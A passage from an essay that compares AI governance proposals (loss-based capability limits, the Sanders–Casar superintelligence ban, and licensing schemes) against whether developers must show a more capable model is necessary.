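Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary that shares OpenAI's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair while the proposal names no limit and nobody to check compliance. If an independent body could stop a developer from passing a threshold, the limits would be real, but the developer could still get approval without showing that anyone needed the more capable model.

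The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, the loss L is the average of −ln p, and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

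Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws relied too much on the scale of pretraining while companies were turning to other ways of improving models. Kaplan's reply concerns how to measure a limit, so it doesn't change what a developer must show on reaching one.

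A good measure of capability could support a necessity test requiring customers to use the least capable model adequate for the task. Loss would be a poor measure for this purpose, because a model with higher loss but more reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than one with lower loss.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence even if a developer proved that nothing else would cure a disease. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

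According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also pause work on other advanced AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Its rules are meant to ensure "safe and secure" development, which suggests an acceptability test, though the department could conceivably ask about alternatives too.

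The ban on superintelligence may also cover existing models. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or possessing a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to do this. If they are right, the bill would outlaw those models because of their capabilities, even if people used them only to translate letters. A permission test would instead restrict what a model could access. But it would do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it, which is the sponsors' main concern.

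When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. He thinks this ban might win some Republican support.

Academic proposals for licensing put the burden of proof on the developer without banning the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licences for frontier models alongside safety standards, risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny. A developer could meet all of these requirements without comparing its model with a simpler one.

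In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer has demonstrated that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A licensing agency could decide that an AI agent isn't appropriate for controlling a chlorine valve when an ordinary controller would do. For this to be a dependable necessity test, the licence would need a separate condition that the applicant had tried the ordinary controller and found it inadequate.
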